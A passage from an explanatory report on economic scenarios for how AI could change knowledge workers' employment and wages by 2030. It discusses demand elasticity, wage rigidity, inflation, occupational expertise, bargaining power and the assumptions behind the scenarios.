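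The fall in knowledge jobs therefore depends heavily on how many new tasks appear. In the substantial scenario, the economists assume that one new knowledge task appears for every four that AI automates. They cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 and appeared at about half the rate of automated ones from 1987 to 2017, so the scenario's ratio is about half that of recent decades. Knowledge jobs fall 4.8 percent in the scenario once everyone has moved. With the 1987–2017 ratio, the model's equations give a fall of 3.2 percent, and with the 1947–87 ratio, about 0.4 percent.

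### What would make knowledge work grow

Anthropic reports that some economists who reviewed a draft questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all, and it lists this criticism as unresolved. Their doubt is reasonable because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, productivity gains can add jobs or raise pay when demand for the output grows at least as much as productivity.

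*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two conditions for an occupation to expand when part of its work gets cheaper. Customers must respond strongly to lower prices, and technology must be a poor substitute for the human part of the job. Economists call this kind of expansion the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption.

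Korinek and colleagues can't represent this combination, because they use the same σ for both conditions. A low value makes the human part of a job hard to replace, but it also means customers barely respond to a lower price.

How much demand must grow to keep knowledge workers as busy as before depends on whether AI helps them or does some of their work alone. If a legal case needs ten hours at $100 an hour and AI cuts the cost of four of those hours by 36 percent, the price falls from $1,000 to about $855 either way. If AI helps the lawyer, the case still takes 8.55 hours, so the firm needs 17 percent more cases to keep its lawyers as busy, which requires a demand elasticity of 1. If AI does the four hours alone, the lawyer works only six hours, so the firm needs 67 percent more cases from the same price cut, which requires an elasticity of about 3.3.

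The model's equations give a similar threshold. If the other settings of the substantial scenario stay the same, knowledge employment stops shrinking only when σ reaches about 3.6, seven times the value the economists chose. The threshold is about 2.4 in the modest scenario, where AI automates less work and more new tasks appear.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates AI workers in a labor market where hiring takes time, and its results fit this pattern. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, even though purchases grow by a larger percentage than prices fall. The increase is 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 points with an elasticity of 8. AI does about a third of the work in every case. With an elasticity of 1.5, firms employ 21.6 fewer people on average, and reduced hiring accounts for 13 of them, so most of the loss would not show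 up as layoffs.

Evidence on demand is limited, and some of it is discouraging. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that demand on online freelance markets fell 20 to 50 percent for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, while demand for AI-related work rose. Freelance sites are a small and unusual part of the labor market, since a client can drop a freelancer overnight. Still, cheaper writing did not attract enough new customers to keep the writers busy. The reviewers' doubt is strongest for occupations where AI mostly assists workers, and the substantial scenario assumes that AI mostly does not play that role.

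### Changing occupation

Knowledge workers who lose their jobs can look for work in either group, but searching outside their own group is less productive. Korinek and colleagues measure this with a search discount. They use monthly American survey data for 2010–19, in which 19 percent of unemployed knowledge workers who found a job found it outside knowledge work, while 11 percent of other unemployed workers who found a job found it in knowledge work. From these figures they calculate a discount of 0.17, so an hour spent looking in the other group counts for about a sixth of an hour spent looking in one's own.

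The economists keep the discount at 0.17 in the modest scenario and lower it to 0.08 in the substantial scenario and 0.04 in the extreme one. One reason is that the average covers occupations with very different rates of leaving knowledge work. Unemployed sales and office workers who find a job leave knowledge work 28 percent of the time, but managers and professionals do so only 10 percent of the time. The 10 percent rate alone would imply a discount of about 0.09. The economists also expect leaving knowledge work to be harder when many people try it at once. This is plausible, but AI hasn't yet displaced enough workers for anyone to measure it.

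The scenarios also differ in the pace of hiring. Each month, employers outside knowledge work advertise openings for a quarter of the extra workers they need in the substantial scenario and half in the extreme scenario. The faster advertising in the extreme scenario partly offsets the harder search. Americans surveyed for the project expected slower rehiring than in the substantial scenario. The median respondent's answer implied about eight months to find work in a new occupation, compared with three months for an ordinary job search.

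The model optimistically assumes that people who leave knowledge work for other occupations earn full pay from the first day, so a former software engineer immediately makes as much as an experienced electrician. Korinek and colleagues cite research showing that displaced workers who find new jobs typically lose 10 to 20 percent of their pay, with the losses concentrated among those who change occupation. The 5.9 percent gain is therefore a better guide to the pay of people who were already electricians than to the pay of those who become electricians.

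### Lower pay or fewer jobs

Wage rigidity determines how much a fall in demand for knowledge workers lowers their pay and how much it reduces their employment. Employers keep everyone if pay drops far enough; otherwise, they employ fewer people at the higher wage.

The economists assume that half of the gap between actual pay and the pay that would employ everyone closes each year. They also reran the extreme scenario with other speeds:

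| Extreme scenario, start of 2030 | Pay adjusts at once | Half the gap closes each year (main run) | A quarter closes each year | A tenth closes each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge workers' wage, against the no-AI path | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
| Knowledge jobs, since mid-2026 | −1.3% | −21.5% | −25.9% | −28.5% |
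| Other workers' wage, against the no-AI path | +70.1% | +33.6% | +25.8% | +21.1% |
| Total pay of knowledge workers, against the no-AI path | about −43% | −31% | about −28% | about −27% |

The 42 percent fall is so large because AI has taken over more than 40 percent of knowledge work by then, and nearly all the workers have to crowd into the remaining tasks to stay employed. With σ at 0.5, employers take on 1 percent more people only if pay falls by about 2 percent.

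At the other end of the table, wages alone give a misleadingly good picture. Knowledge workers with jobs earn 2.8 percent more than they would have without AI, but nearly a quarter of the group is unemployed and its total pay is down by more than a quarter. (The figures for total pay marked "about" come from multiplying the change in the wage by the change in jobs.) The average wage across the whole economy is even more misleading, because people without jobs drop out of it. It is 1.6 percent above the no-AI path when pay adjusts at once and 11.9 percent above it when pay is most rigid.

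Wage rigidity also determines whether knowledge workers' wages end up above or below the no-AI path in the substantial scenario. If a quarter of the gap closes each year instead of half, their wages are 0.7 percent above that path, and if a tenth closes, they are 1.4 percent above it. Their unemployment rate rises from 4.5 percent to 5.1 percent in the first case and 5.4 percent in the second. "Flat" pay in this scenario therefore depends partly on how quickly employers are assumed to adjust wages, and Korinek and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed on a value for this.

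### How often employers cut pay

American payroll records suggest that employers rarely cut base pay (the hourly rate or contracted salary). In *Aggregate Nominal Wage Adjustments* (2019), Grigsby, Hurst and Yildirmaz studied about 20 million workers a month at clients of the payroll company ADP from 2008 to 2016. In a given year, only 2.4 percent of those who stayed with their employer took a cut in base pay, and about a third had no change. Among salaried workers, 3.6 percent took a cut, rising to 6.6 percent during the Great Recession.

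Other researchers find far more wage cuts. Jardim, Solon and Vigdor (2019), in *How Prevalent Is Downward Rigidity in Nominal Wages?*, used payroll records from Washington State and found that in every period they examined, at least 20 percent of people who kept their jobs had a lower nominal wage than a year earlier. Elsby and Solon, in *How Prevalent is Downward Rigidity in Nominal Wages?*, reviewed studies from several countries and concluded that the share is usually 15 to 25 percent when inflation is low.

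Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of pay. Researchers can divide earnings by hours in the Washington records, so a smaller bonus or less overtime looks like a wage cut. When Grigsby and his coauthors added bonuses to base pay, the share of workers whose pay fell rose from 2.4 to 16 percent. This matters for knowledge workers because bonuses are a larger share of earnings for higher-paid workers, at about 3 percent of annual earnings in the middle of the base-pay distribution and about 10 percent at the 95th percentile. An employer can cut a bonus without cutting salary, but a one-time cut of that size covers only part of an 11.5 percent gap and very little of a 42 percent one.

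Employers often don't cut pay even when they could. Bertheau, Kudlyak and colleagues (2025), in *Why Firms Lay Off Workers Instead of Cutting Wages*, surveyed Danish firms and linked the answers to official records. Employers said that pay cuts damage morale and make people quit, including people the firm wants to keep, while layoffs let managers choose who goes. Only 15 percent of firms with falling revenue had cut wages. Among firms that had laid people off, 73 percent agreed that lower pay would not have saved the jobs. That answer also makes sense for automation, since a lower salary doesn't help much if software does the task for a fraction of the cost.

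Korinek and colleagues defend their faster adjustment by arguing that wages become less rigid when a shock is large, visible and permanent. They say nominal pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020. But only 6.6 percent of salaried workers took one in the Great Recession, which is too few to call common. The 2020 episode is stronger evidence. *Nominal Wage Adjustments during the Pandemic Recession* (Grigsby, Hurst and colleagues, 2021) found as many cuts in three months as in the whole Great Recession, mostly among high earners. But the cuts were short-lived and came at firms that were also shedding many jobs, so they didn't replace layoffs. For people who keep their jobs, Korinek and colleagues themselves say the evidence points to only a tenth of the gap closing each year. Pay is much more flexible when people change jobs. The real economy could therefore have steadier wages and more unemployment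 than the main run, closer to the results to its right in the table.

### Letting inflation make the cut

At 2.5 percent inflation, a salary frozen in dollars loses 2.4 percent of its purchasing power each year (1 ÷ 1.025 = 0.976). Compared with a no-AI path that grows by 1.67 percent a year, the loss is about 4 percent a year (0.976 ÷ 1.0167 = 0.960).

A pay freeze therefore takes about three years to put wages 11.5 percent below the no-AI path, since 0.960 cubed is about 0.885. Reaching 42.2 percent takes about 13 years. Without the 1.67 percent of growth to hold back, the same gaps would take 5 and 22 years. Small raises slow the process considerably, while higher inflation speeds it up:

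| Inflation a year | 11.5% gap, pay frozen | 11.5% gap, 2% raises | 42.2% gap, pay frozen | 42.2% gap, 2% raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3.0 years | 5.7 years | 13.3 years | 25.6 years |
| 4% | 2.2 years | 3.4 years | 9.8 years | 15.2 years |
| 7% | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 6.5 years | 8.5 years |

The extreme scenario's main result is barely possible without nominal pay cuts, and only if employers freeze nearly every knowledge worker's pay from mid-2026 to 2030. The fully flexible result is not possible by then unless employers cut salaries. In the substantial scenario, employers can raise pay by about 4 percent a year and pay still ends up 0.3 percent below the path, so reluctance to cut nominal pay hardly matters.

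### What happened in 2021–23

Recent inflation shows how much real pay can fall this way. *Sticky Wage Norms and the Real Wage Cost of Unexpected Inflation* (Hurst, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) follows about 16 million American workers a month in ADP's records. Most firms give most of their staff the same annual raise, typically about 3 percent. When inflation reached 7 percent in 2021, the usual raise barely moved, and it peaked at about 3.5 percent in 2022 and 2023. Only 1.6 percent of people who stayed in their jobs took a nominal cut in a given year, almost the same share as before the pandemic. Yet the median real wage fell by 4 percent and didn't return to its 2020 level until late 2024.

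Despite a tight labor market, 43 percent of people who stayed with one employer from December 2020 to December 2024 ended up with lower real pay, losing about 9 percent on average. In the four years before the pandemic, the share was 21 percent. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2023) found that 57 percent of workers in its sample got a real raise in 2019 but only 45 percent did in 2022, although nominal raises were larger. It estimated that about 63 percent would have gotten a real raise in 2022 if inflation had stayed at its 2019 rate.

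Better-paid workers lost more to inflation at first. In 2021, real pay kept growing in the bottom fifth of the wage distribution and fell by about 2 percent in the rest. People in low-paid jobs changed employers more often, which was the best way to keep up with prices. Hurst and colleagues estimate that each extra point of inflation added 0.96 points to the raises of people who changed jobs and 0.27 points to the raises of those who stayed. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Workers Keep Up With Inflation*, explain that workers look for other jobs after a surprise rise in prices because their pay adjusts slowly. The extra job changes then raise vacancies, so the labor market looks strong while real wages fall. Knowledge workers would find it harder to change jobs in a market that AI is shrinking, and inflation could then lower their real pay more than it did in 2021–23.

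Inflation can lower real wages this way only so far. By the end of 2025, real wages were still about 7 percent below their 2017–19 trend, or 4 percent below the slower trend of 2000–2019. Even that gap, which took five years and inflation that peaked at 9 percent, is well short of 11.5 percent. The inflation was also a surprise, and Hurst and colleagues expect that firms would have raised their usual increases if it had lasted, much as American unions responded to inflation in the 1970s with cost-of-living clauses. The 13-year figure in the table therefore assumes that workers would accept a freeze for far longer than they probably would.

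Some countries also have laws or customs that stop inflation from eroding real pay. Belgium links wages to prices automatically, and real wages there were back to their earlier level by 2023, while those in Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark had not recovered by the end of 2024. Indeed Hiring Lab, part of the job site Indeed, publishes an inflation-adjusted index of advertised pay. In January 2026 the euro area index was still 3.8 percent below its January 2021 level, while the American and British ones were back to about their starting level. If AI lowered demand for knowledge workers equally everywhere, it could therefore reduce real pay in one country and jobs in another.

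Central banks could make the adjustment easier by tolerating somewhat more inflation. If pay doesn't fall in shrinking occupations, relative pay can still adjust through raises in the growing ones, which push up prices. *Monetary Policy in Times of Structural Reallocation*, by Guerrieri, Lorenzoni and colleagues, studies shifts in demand between sectors after the pandemic and concludes that the best policy lets inflation run above target even when unemployment is high. The model by Korinek and colleagues has no inflation or central bank, so its rigidity setting has to stand in for the effects of both.

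Inflation was eroding raises again in 2026, but AI was not the cause. According to the consultancy RSM, tariffs and an energy shock pushed up prices while wages grew at a yearly rate of 3.1 percent in the second quarter. That wage figure comes from the Employment Cost Index, a government measure of what employers pay for the same jobs over time.

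## Looking inside an occupation: expertise, the supply of graduates and bargaining power

Anthropic's economists project a single average wage for all knowledge workers, including surgeons, programmers and filing clerks. That average can stay flat while AI raises some people's pay by 10 percent and cuts other people's by as much. Anyone asking about a particular job needs research on what happens inside an occupation when machines take over part of its work.

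### Easy tasks and expert tasks

After 1980, computers took over much of the routine work of two kinds of American clerk. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Inventory clerks checked stock against the records, compiled inventories and worked out prices. Both occupations were heavily exposed to the new technology, so a forecaster who looked only at exposure would have expected similar results for both. The figures that Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, give for 1980 and 2018 look like this:

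| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Change | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |
| Both together | 2.16 million | 2.59 million | +20% | about $13.40 | about $14.90 | about +11% |

The bottom row averages the two groups' pay, weighted by jobs. A forecast of an 11 percent real raise for "clerks" would have been right on average but not useful to either group.

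Autor and Thompson trace the difference to the tasks that computers left behind. They assume that a worker has to do everything in a job that machines don't do, and that people with more expertise can do the work of people with less, but not the reverse. Computers took basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them the problem-solving, which fewer people can do, so pay rose and employment fell. Inventory clerks lost the more demanding part of their work and kept the counting, weighing and shelving. Because almost anyone can do those tasks, many more people took the jobs and pay fell. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) describes inventory work as more accessible but less lucrative.

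To test this on 303 occupations, they compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018, scoring a task as more expert if its description used rare words from a recognizable field. Relative to other occupations, pay fell where expert tasks disappeared and rose where easy tasks disappeared. Changes in expertise worked like changes in the supply of qualified people. The number of tasks had a separate effect that resembled a change in demand, as occupations that gained tasks grew and those that lost tasks shrank.

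The evidence is better for pay than for jobs. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping. They rule this out in their model by assuming that demand for an occupation's output responds strongly to its price, while Anthropic's economists assume a weak response. The pay figures also describe the occupation, not the people who were in it. A clerk who had left accounting by 2018 because the work became too hard isn't counted in the average.

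Pay in the two occupations diverged by about 1.2 percent a year. At that rate, pay for two similar groups of knowledge workers would differ by about 4 percent by the start of 2030, much more than the 0.3 percent gap between pay for knowledge workers as a whole and its no-AI path in Anthropic's substantial scenario.

Under this theory, a junior lawyer's pay depends on which tasks AI takes over. If it takes document review and leaves advice and argument, junior posts pay more, but firms hire fewer people because fewer new lawyers are ready for that work. If AI does the legal reasoning and leaves collecting and filing papers, firms can hire people without law degrees, and pay falls. The effect on programmers is harder to predict. Employers paid them for writing code, and according to Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, companies could still judge engineers by that skill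 in 2025 but needed another measure in 2026. Programmers will resemble accounting clerks if finding the faults in AI's code takes more expertise than writing code did, and inventory clerks if it takes less.

AI can make work easier without lowering pay, because it also raises output. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) describes two opposing effects on wages. AI lowers the expertise needed to enter an occupation, which brings in competitors, but it also makes everyone in the occupation more productive. The Stanford economist Lukas Althoff expects the productivity effect to be stronger. He concludes that simpler tasks will raise everyone's wages and that lower-skilled workers will gain most, according to *Study*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

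### Lower pay with no jobs lost

Employers can also pay less without replacing anyone with machines. In *The Commoditization of Labor*, Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026) study what happens when companies standardize work. Warehouse workers once had to remember where the goods were, but now they follow directions from a handheld device. Employers still need people for this work, but they can replace one worker with another much more easily.

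In their model, the output of a job depends on the quality of the company's system (z) and on how well the worker suits the job (ω):

output = z^s × ω^(1 − s)

Here s is the share of tasks that the system standardizes. When s is 0.5, a worker who suits the job twice as well as another produces 41 percent more. When s is 0.9, the difference is 7 percent. A company with a good system therefore stops being choosy. It can fill an empty post quickly, so it loses little when someone quits and has less reason to pay people to stay. Rearranging the model's equation for pay gives

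wage = (output per worker − value of the empty job) × e ÷ (1 + e)

where e measures how readily workers move toward an employer that pays more. Suppose a worker produces $60 an hour, the empty job is worth $10 an hour to the company because it could hire someone else, and e is 4. The wage is $40. If standardization raises output to $70 and the value of the empty job to $25, the wage drops to $36. (In the full model e changes as well.)

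Fukui and colleagues fitted the model to American companies in 1980 and then let companies invest in standardization. They set the cost of that investment to reproduce the growth of companies with more than 10,000 employees up to 2023. In the model, wages at those companies fall by about 8 percent while output per worker rises by more than 25 percent, so labor's share of their output drops by roughly a quarter. Wages elsewhere rise slightly. The largest companies' pay advantage over the smallest shrinks from more than 50 percent to about 30 percent. In actual data, it fell from almost 60 percent in the 1980s to about 20 percent in the 2010s.

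Standardization reduces labor's share only if some companies standardize more than others. If identical companies all standardize, labor's share stays the same, because workers can also replace their employers easily. A McDonald's worker threatened with dismissal can go to Burger King. Most employers can buy much the same AI systems, so labor's share would fall mainly if the biggest companies built something better around those systems.

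Kim (2026), in *Discussion of "The Commoditization of Labor"*, argues that better working conditions or closer monitoring could also have shrunk the large-company pay advantage, and would like to see direct proof that large companies have standardized more. Fukui and colleagues do have survey data in which companies with more than 5,000 employees spend about a third as much per hire as companies with fewer than 100, but the sample isn't representative, and none of their evidence concerns AI. The result also depends on the assumption that unfilled jobs keep their value. In an appendix that drops this assumption, more standardization lowers output per worker and raises labor's share.

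A large software company may pay a programmer well partly because she knows its code and a newcomer would need months to learn it. By this argument, once an AI system can explain the code to anyone, her pay drifts down toward what smaller companies offer, while the company employs as many programmers as before. She should also find it easier to get another job. That last prediction fits poorly with the 5.6 percent unemployment rate that SIEPR reports for new graduates in early 2026, so standardization alone can't explain the job market for people starting out.

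### Two lawyers in the same job

Autor and Thompson expect automation to raise or lower pay across a whole occupation. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, expect some workers within the same occupation to gain and others to lose. Their starting example is the junior associate at a law firm, who has traditionally spent much of the week reviewing documents and could now spend that time with clients or on harder legal work.

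They treat pay as depending on a worker's skill at each task, weighted by the time the job gives to that task. When AI takes over a task, the time goes to the remaining tasks in proportion. Leaving aside changes that affect everyone in the occupation,

change in pay ≈ share of time on the automated task × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

Suppose two junior lawyers each spend 40 percent of their time on document review. The first is 35 percent better than usual at review (0.3 in logarithms) and ordinary at the rest of the job. The second is ordinary at review and 35 percent better than usual at the rest. When AI does all the review, the logarithm of the first lawyer's pay changes by 0.4 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.12, a fall in pay of 11 percent. The second lawyer's changes by 0.4 × (0.3 − 0) = +0.12, a rise of 13 percent. A measure of AI exposure would give both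 lawyers the same score.

Nobody observes skill at each task directly, so Freund and Mann inferred it from the jobs people choose and what they earn in them. If someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, her engineering wage reveals her skill at coding, and comparing it with her wage as an economist shows how well she writes. They grouped about 19,000 official task descriptions into 38 kinds of task, had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on each kind, and estimated workers' skills from a survey that has followed Americans since 1979. Then, in their model, they automated the part of each task that earlier researchers had rated as fully automatable by language models.

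On average, workers with moderate exposure gain and workers with high exposure lose. The return to social skills rises and the return to analytical skills falls, and because analytical skills are most common among high earners, low earners do slightly better. A programmer whose strength is analysis would probably lose, and one who is good at finding out what a client needs would gain. People who *stay* in highly exposed occupations have both the biggest gains and the biggest losses. Many of those who lose stay because AI has also lowered the value of their skill in the other jobs they might take.

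An earlier version, Freund and Mann (2025), differs on who leaves. In that version, office workers who specialized in processing information left their jobs and took large pay cuts, while those who stayed tended to gain. The change between versions is a reason to be cautious about the details. In both versions, though, exposure is a poor guide to any one person's pay. In the 2025 version, average pay even rose in the most exposed occupations, largely because different people were doing the jobs. A rising average for programmers in 2030 could therefore hide losses among people who were programmers in 2026.

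Two of their assumptions pull the average in opposite directions. They assume employers can rent as many machines as they like at a fixed price, which favors higher wages. But they also assume AI is only just productive enough for employers to use it, which favors lower wages and is close to Acemoglu and Restrepo's "so-so" automation. They hold each worker's skills fixed too, which fits junior lawyers badly because the first years of the job are mostly for learning those skills.

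### Fewer graduates

If knowledge work pays badly, fewer young people may train for it, and scarcity could then hold up the pay of those who do. Economists call the underlying idea the race between education and technology. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, applies it to American pay from the nineteenth century onward. New technology raises the demand for educated workers, schools and colleges raise the supply, and the pay gap widens when demand grows faster:

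rise in graduates' pay advantage ≈ (rise in relative demand − rise in relative supply) ÷ elasticity of substitution

The elasticity measures how easily employers can use graduates in place of other workers. In the 1970s a surge of graduates slightly narrowed the wage gap between the two groups. After 1980, computers raised demand for graduates while growth in their supply slowed, and the gap grew until about 2015. Americans born in 1951 had 5.9 more years of schooling than those born in 1876, while those born in 1993 had only 1.13 more than those born in 1951.

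Enrollment changes pay slowly, though. A student who decides against college in the fall of 2026 would have graduated in the spring of 2030, a few months after Anthropic's projection ends. If graduates start at 40 percent of the workforce and work for 40 years, and every entering class from 2026 on is 10 percent smaller, graduates will fall to 39 percent of the workforce by about 2040. With an elasticity of 1.5, that would raise their pay advantage by 2.8 percent. About half of the increase would come from higher pay for graduates, and the rest from lower pay for other workers, who would face more competition from the people who skipped college. Even if entering classes halved, graduates' pay would be only about 7 percent higher by 2040. That wouldn't make up for the 11.5 percent gap in Anthropic's extreme scenario, and it would come ten years after the projection ends.

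The number of graduates in a single field can fall faster than the total, because students can change subjects more easily than they can give up college. If many students abandoned computer science while companies still wanted junior programmers, there could be a shortage in the early 2030s, and companies could raise starting pay.

That condition has mattered recently. Katz's model predicts a larger pay advantage for graduates in the 2020s than they have. The supply of graduates has grown slowly, yet their pay advantage has been flat since 2015. McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium?* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis), attributes this to slower growth in demand for graduates relative to people who finished only high school. If AI weakens demand further, smaller graduating classes might only slow the decline in graduates' pay advantage. And if Hosseini and Lichtinger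 are right that AI lets less-trained people into expert jobs, the number of graduates is no longer a good measure of competition for those jobs.

### Who sets the pay

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank partly funded by labor unions, argues that employers held down wages and economists wrongly blamed technology. Changing jobs is hard because people have to search, rearrange child care and commutes, and perhaps switch health insurance. An employer can therefore pay a worker somewhat less than the value she adds without losing her. How much less depends on unions, the minimum wage and how easily she could find other work. When employers have this power, wages can vary widely at the same level of employment.

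EPI reports that since the late 1970s only the top tenth of earners have had wage growth close to productivity growth, although the size of the gap for everyone else depends partly on which price indexes one uses. It blames falling union membership, a neglected minimum wage and long periods of high unemployment. Its best evidence is the late 1990s, when the internet spread, productivity growth picked up, unemployment fell very low and pay rose across the board. If new technology held wages down, workers should have done badly in those years. Productivity grew about 1.5 percent a year in the business cycle that began in 2007, down from 2.4 percent in the one that began in 1990, so it is hard to blame a rush of new technology for weak pay after 2007.

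Katz calculates that rising returns to education explain 75 percent of the growth in American wage inequality from 1980 to 2000. EPI disputes his method as well as his history. It objects that economists rarely observe technology raising the demand for graduates. Instead, they infer it from pay, assuming that employers compete so hard that only supply and demand could have changed pay. The two are closer on recent decades, since Katz attributes only 33 percent of the growth in inequality from 2000 to 2023 to education, leaving more to be explained by other causes.

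Newer research supports part of EPI's case. Baksy, Caratelli and Engbom (2026), in *The Long-Term Decline of the U.S. Job Ladder*, estimate that American workers are about half as likely to get a better-paying offer from another employer as they were in the 1980s. They link the decline to growing concentration among employers and to noncompete agreements, which bar people from working for a rival. They calculate that these changes have cut real wage growth by 0.68 percentage points a year, about a third of the slowdown since 1980. If employers' growing power lowered wage growth in Anthropic's no-AI path by another 0.68 points a year, knowledge workers' real pay in the substantial scenario would rise by about 3 percent by 2030 instead of 5.7 percent, even with the same AI capabilities.

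### The reply, and how to tell

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's technology-based account, automation lowers labor's share of income even in a perfectly competitive market, so a falling share doesn't prove that employers are using their power to hold down pay. Wages can even rise as the share falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) shows that for any amount of capital per worker, there is a labor share at which wages are highest. If labor's share is above that level, further automation lowers the share and raises the wage.

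Technology can also produce what looks like a loss of bargaining power. *Study* (Dizikes, 2026), an article from MIT's news office, describes research coauthored by Daron Acemoglu on American companies since 1980. These companies often automated the jobs of people who earned a premium over comparable workers, because those people were the most expensive to keep. The premium disappeared because a machine took the job. EPI could accept much of this, because it agrees that employers with more bargaining power use new technology to claim more of a company's output. But it thinks the remedy is stronger unions and low unemployment, whatever the technology.

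The two accounts differ on investment. If automation is lowering labor's share of income, companies must be buying the machines that do the work. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI. If labor's share fell as far by 2030 as in that scenario, but without a comparable increase in computers, software and buildings, the share labor lost would be going to profit margins, and employers' power would be the better explanation.

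Changes in employment can also help show whether employers have been underpaying workers. When a minimum wage or a union contract raises pay in a competitive market, employers hire fewer people. Employers who have been underpaying can absorb the raise and keep everyone, and EPI notes that studies of large minimum-wage increases often find no significant loss of jobs. Few knowledge workers earn the minimum wage, though, so comparing states would be more useful for them. California refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements, while many other states enforce them, and programmers in both can use the same AI. If the pay of programmers exposed to AI falls equally in both, technology is the more likely cause. If it falls mainly in states that enforce noncompetes, the more likely cause is employers' power over workers who can't leave for a rival.

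The pay data don't yet include that comparison, but *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) finds lower pay in the most exposed jobs, no detectable loss of employment, and fewer moves between employers. If demand for those workers had simply fallen, some of them should have lost their jobs as well.

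## Choosing the assumptions and comparing rival projections

Anthropic's three scenarios use the same equations and differ only in the inputs the economists chose. The mid-2026 inputs rely on data, but the 2030 inputs are guesses, and they determine whether knowledge workers' pay ends up above, on or below the no-AI path.

### How much work AI can do

Korinek and colleagues assume that AI could affect 14 percent of the country's work in mid-2026, weighted by pay. The figure comes from research by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, who is also one of the five economists behind the scenarios. They scored each occupation by the share of working time spent on tasks for which people use Claude significantly. Tasks where Claude only assists count half, and tasks with little use count as zero. The average score is 22 percent in knowledge occupations and 1 percent in the others. Because the scores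 measure what people used one company's product for by late 2025, they probably understate what AI could do.

The economists use 20, 30 and 50 percent for 2030. These are the low end, the middle and nearly the high end of ratings, published in 2024, of the share of tasks that language models could feasibly do. AI has improved faster since then than most people expected. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also expected too little, and only the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94 percent in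 September.

Korinek and colleagues compare their extreme scenario with more radical forecasts, including *AI 2027*, a detailed story of AI's progress to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as their story had described. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, although they expect it to take longer because computing power and research staff will grow more slowly. Anthropic writes that its extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. On this timetable such AI could exist before 2030, but employers would have little time to reorganize knowledge work around it before the projection ends.

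### How widely employers use it

According to Todd, the forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment so far. Pay depends on the work people do with AI, and the data on that are harder to interpret.

Korinek and colleagues rely on surveys by the US Census Bureau. In late 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI, and those firms employed about 32 percent of workers. These firms use AI for only a few tasks, and not every time, so the economists assume that in mid-2026 AI handled 10 percent of the work it could affect. They assume this share will rise to 20, 40 or 60 percent by 2030. That is slower than the recent spread of language models, but businesses took much longer to adopt earlier technologies.

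AI would then be used in 4, 12 or 30 percent of all work by 2030, up from 1.4 percent. Todd reports a much higher starting point. AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4 percent. On that measure, AI use had already passed the modest scenario's level for 2030. Todd forecasts 12 percent by 2027, which is the substantial scenario's level for 2030.

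The two measures count different things, since a task can involve AI without getting much faster. If AI had made 5.7 percent of the country's work 42 percent faster, the speedup the substantial scenario assumes for mid-2026, it would already have added about 1.2 percent to productivity (0.6 × 0.057 × 0.35), more than a normal year's growth. Either much of the assisted work saves little time, or official statistics don't yet show the savings. The modest scenario therefore seems to underestimate how much AI is used, but it could still be right about the effect on productivity.

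### How much it saves and how often it works alone

The starting gain per instance ranges from 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, which means people work 35 to 57 percent faster. The economists chose this range from field trials and companies that adopted early. Anthropic's estimate from conversations with Claude was 1.6, which would make people about five times as fast. The extreme scenario rises to 0.80 by 2030, half of Anthropic's 1.6, while the modest one stays at 0.30.

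The share of uses in which AI works alone also comes from data on Claude use. Anthropic's researchers sort conversations by whether the user delegates a task or works through it with the model. About half of the conversations in the chat product look like delegation, as do three-quarters of the requests that companies' own software sends to Claude. These two shares are the modest and substantial values. The extreme value of 90 percent represents an economy where people routinely hand whole jobs to AI agents. Someone who delegates a task may still spend an hour checking the result, or may never have paid anyone to do it, so these shares are weak evidence of how much paid work disappears. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, although a higher share makes the outlook for workers worse.

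### Changing one setting at a time

The substantial scenario can produce a rise or a fall in wages even with these settings unchanged. Wages end up 1.9 percent above the no-AI path only once everyone who needs a new occupation has found one. If nobody could leave knowledge work and employers adjusted pay at once, knowledge workers' pay would be about 8 percent below that path under the model's equations.

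The next table shows both limits again with one setting changed to its modest or extreme value. The figures are approximate solutions to the model's equations.

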